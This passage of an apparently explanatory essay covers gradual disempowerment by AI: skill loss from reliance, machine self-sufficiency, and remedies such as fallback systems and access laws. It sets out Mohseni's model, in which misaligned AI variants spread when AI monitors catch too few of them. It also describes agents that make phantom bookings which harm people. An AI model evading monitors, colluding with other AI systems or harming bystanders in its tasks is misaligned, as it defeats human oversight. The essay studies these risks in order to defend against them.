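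*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process gives people time to understand what is happening and respond. This argument is weaker if responding becomes harder in the meantime. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the right to withdraw a system from the practical ability to do so. A hospital may be free to turn off its scheduling software, but if nobody on the staff remembers how to schedule operations by hand, it would have to cancel them.

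According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), relying on AI weakens people's abilities, which makes them rely on it more. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) similarly claims that each time government officials bypass human judgement because it is slow, their institution becomes less able to exercise it, until people still have their votes and titles but no longer have the expertise to contest a decision.

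There is some evidence that using AI weakens people's skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, and the study does not show that weaker skills led the doctors to use AI more. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same doctors and see whether those whose unaided performance fell most later chose to use AI more often.

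However, people can rely on AI without losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of how people use language models, treats deference as harmful only if it distorts people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Someone who lets an assistant choose a train and can easily overrule it may have more control over their day. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish or incompetent. The case for handing over a decision is stronger when people can take it back, because they may learn only later how well the AI was serving them.

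### Machines that sustain themselves

*Substrate Needs Convergence* claims that machines that stop depending on people altogether could not remain compatible with biological life. Forrest Landry originated the theory, and Remmelt Ellen has written many of its explanations. It differs from gradual disempowerment, which concerns institutions that stop depending on people.

The proposed mechanism is a form of niche construction, in which selection favours machine parts whose side effects help produce more of the same parts. Suppose one type of pump in automated factories leaks a chemical that slows corrosion but kills insects. Factories with that pump last longer and build more pumps. Nobody planned to harm insects, and the control software may not monitor them.

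Selection needs differences that pass from one generation of parts to the next. Engineers can use error-correcting codes to make mistakes in copying software as rare as they like, which would leave few differences for selection to act on. Remmelt's account partly answers this objection, because identical software can have different effects when the machinery around it changes. But the theory has yet to establish that those effects reliably produce more of the parts that caused them, which selection also requires.

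Selection must also be stronger than the efforts to correct it. Mohseni's model of competing AI variants shows what this involves. Aligned variants leave people a share *x*ₐ of the resources, while misaligned ones keep everything and so grow faster. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and remove a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

σ × *q* < *x*ₐ

If aligned variants leave people 10% of the resources and a misaligned variant loses half of its resources when caught, monitors need to catch more than one in five misaligned variants to stop them from spreading. Monitors can fall short of this, especially if they are themselves AI systems from the same population. Suppose they catch 40% when every monitor is aligned and fewer as misaligned variants spread among them. Misaligned variants then die out if they start below half of the population and take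 over if they start above it.

Whether control fails depends on numbers that nobody has measured for a self-sufficient machine system. The theory also gives no timescale, and a drift that took a million years would call for a different response from one that took fifty. Selection might be weaker in a single, centrally managed system than among many competing ones, although its parts could still compete. The theory holds that control is impossible, but even if it were only very difficult, that would be a strong reason not to build machines that can run their own mines and factories.

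### Ways to break the loop

In the shop example, sales affect spending, which in turn affects sales. A law can break this loop by requiring the owner to keep a usable route for humans, however few people use it. If the shop had to spend at least half of its budget on the human page, then with *g* at 1.2, agents' share of sales would level off at 66% instead of reaching 100%. The drawback is that the owner would be spending half of the budget on customers who bring in about a third of sales.

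Cash-acceptance rules work in much the same way. Philadelphia has required most shops to take cash since 2019, and New York City since 2020. New York lets a shop refuse cash if it has a machine that turns banknotes into a prepaid card without charging a fee, so people can still buy things with cash and the shop has some choice about how. Sweden has required its largest banks to keep offering cash services since 2021. But requiring a business to keep an option doesn't stop that option from becoming slow or confusing. Accessibility law partly addresses this by setting quality standards that apply however few disabled customers a business has. A law that protected human users of websites would need to require sites to keep the pages people use and set a standard for those pages.

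Enforcing the standard would require measuring over time how well people can use a service. A company's own figures can be misleading. If 60 of 100 visitors book a room and the other 40 give up for good, next year's success rate could be 100% even if the page hasn't improved. A better method would be to ask a representative group to complete the same tasks each year without an agent, and record how many succeed and how long they take. The group should include people who have stopped using the service.

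Organisations can also protect their ability to work without a system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. The hospital could schedule operations by hand for one day each month, which would keep staff in practice and show whether the fallback works. This costs money even when nothing goes wrong, so a hospital under pressure to cut spending may stop doing it unless a regulator or insurer insists.

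Designers could anticipate some of these effects before they release a system. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* criticises developers for testing AI in a world that does not react to it. In its example, competing AI agents in a city make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and people go hungry while tables stay empty, although every agent has done its job. The paper calls for tests in which other parties can adapt. A test of an agent interface could let simulated shop owners move their budgets and simulated customers switch routes over many rounds, then check what happens to those who never switch. A company could then run a trial in a few regions to estimate *g* from real behaviour.

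Training an agent to value bystanders' influence, as joint empowerment does, would not be enough here, because the shop owner, not the agent, cuts the budget. Timing matters for the other remedies. Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI still depends on human labour, chips and power, and securing commitments while people can still halt the transition, because any agreement they make later will reflect their weaker position.
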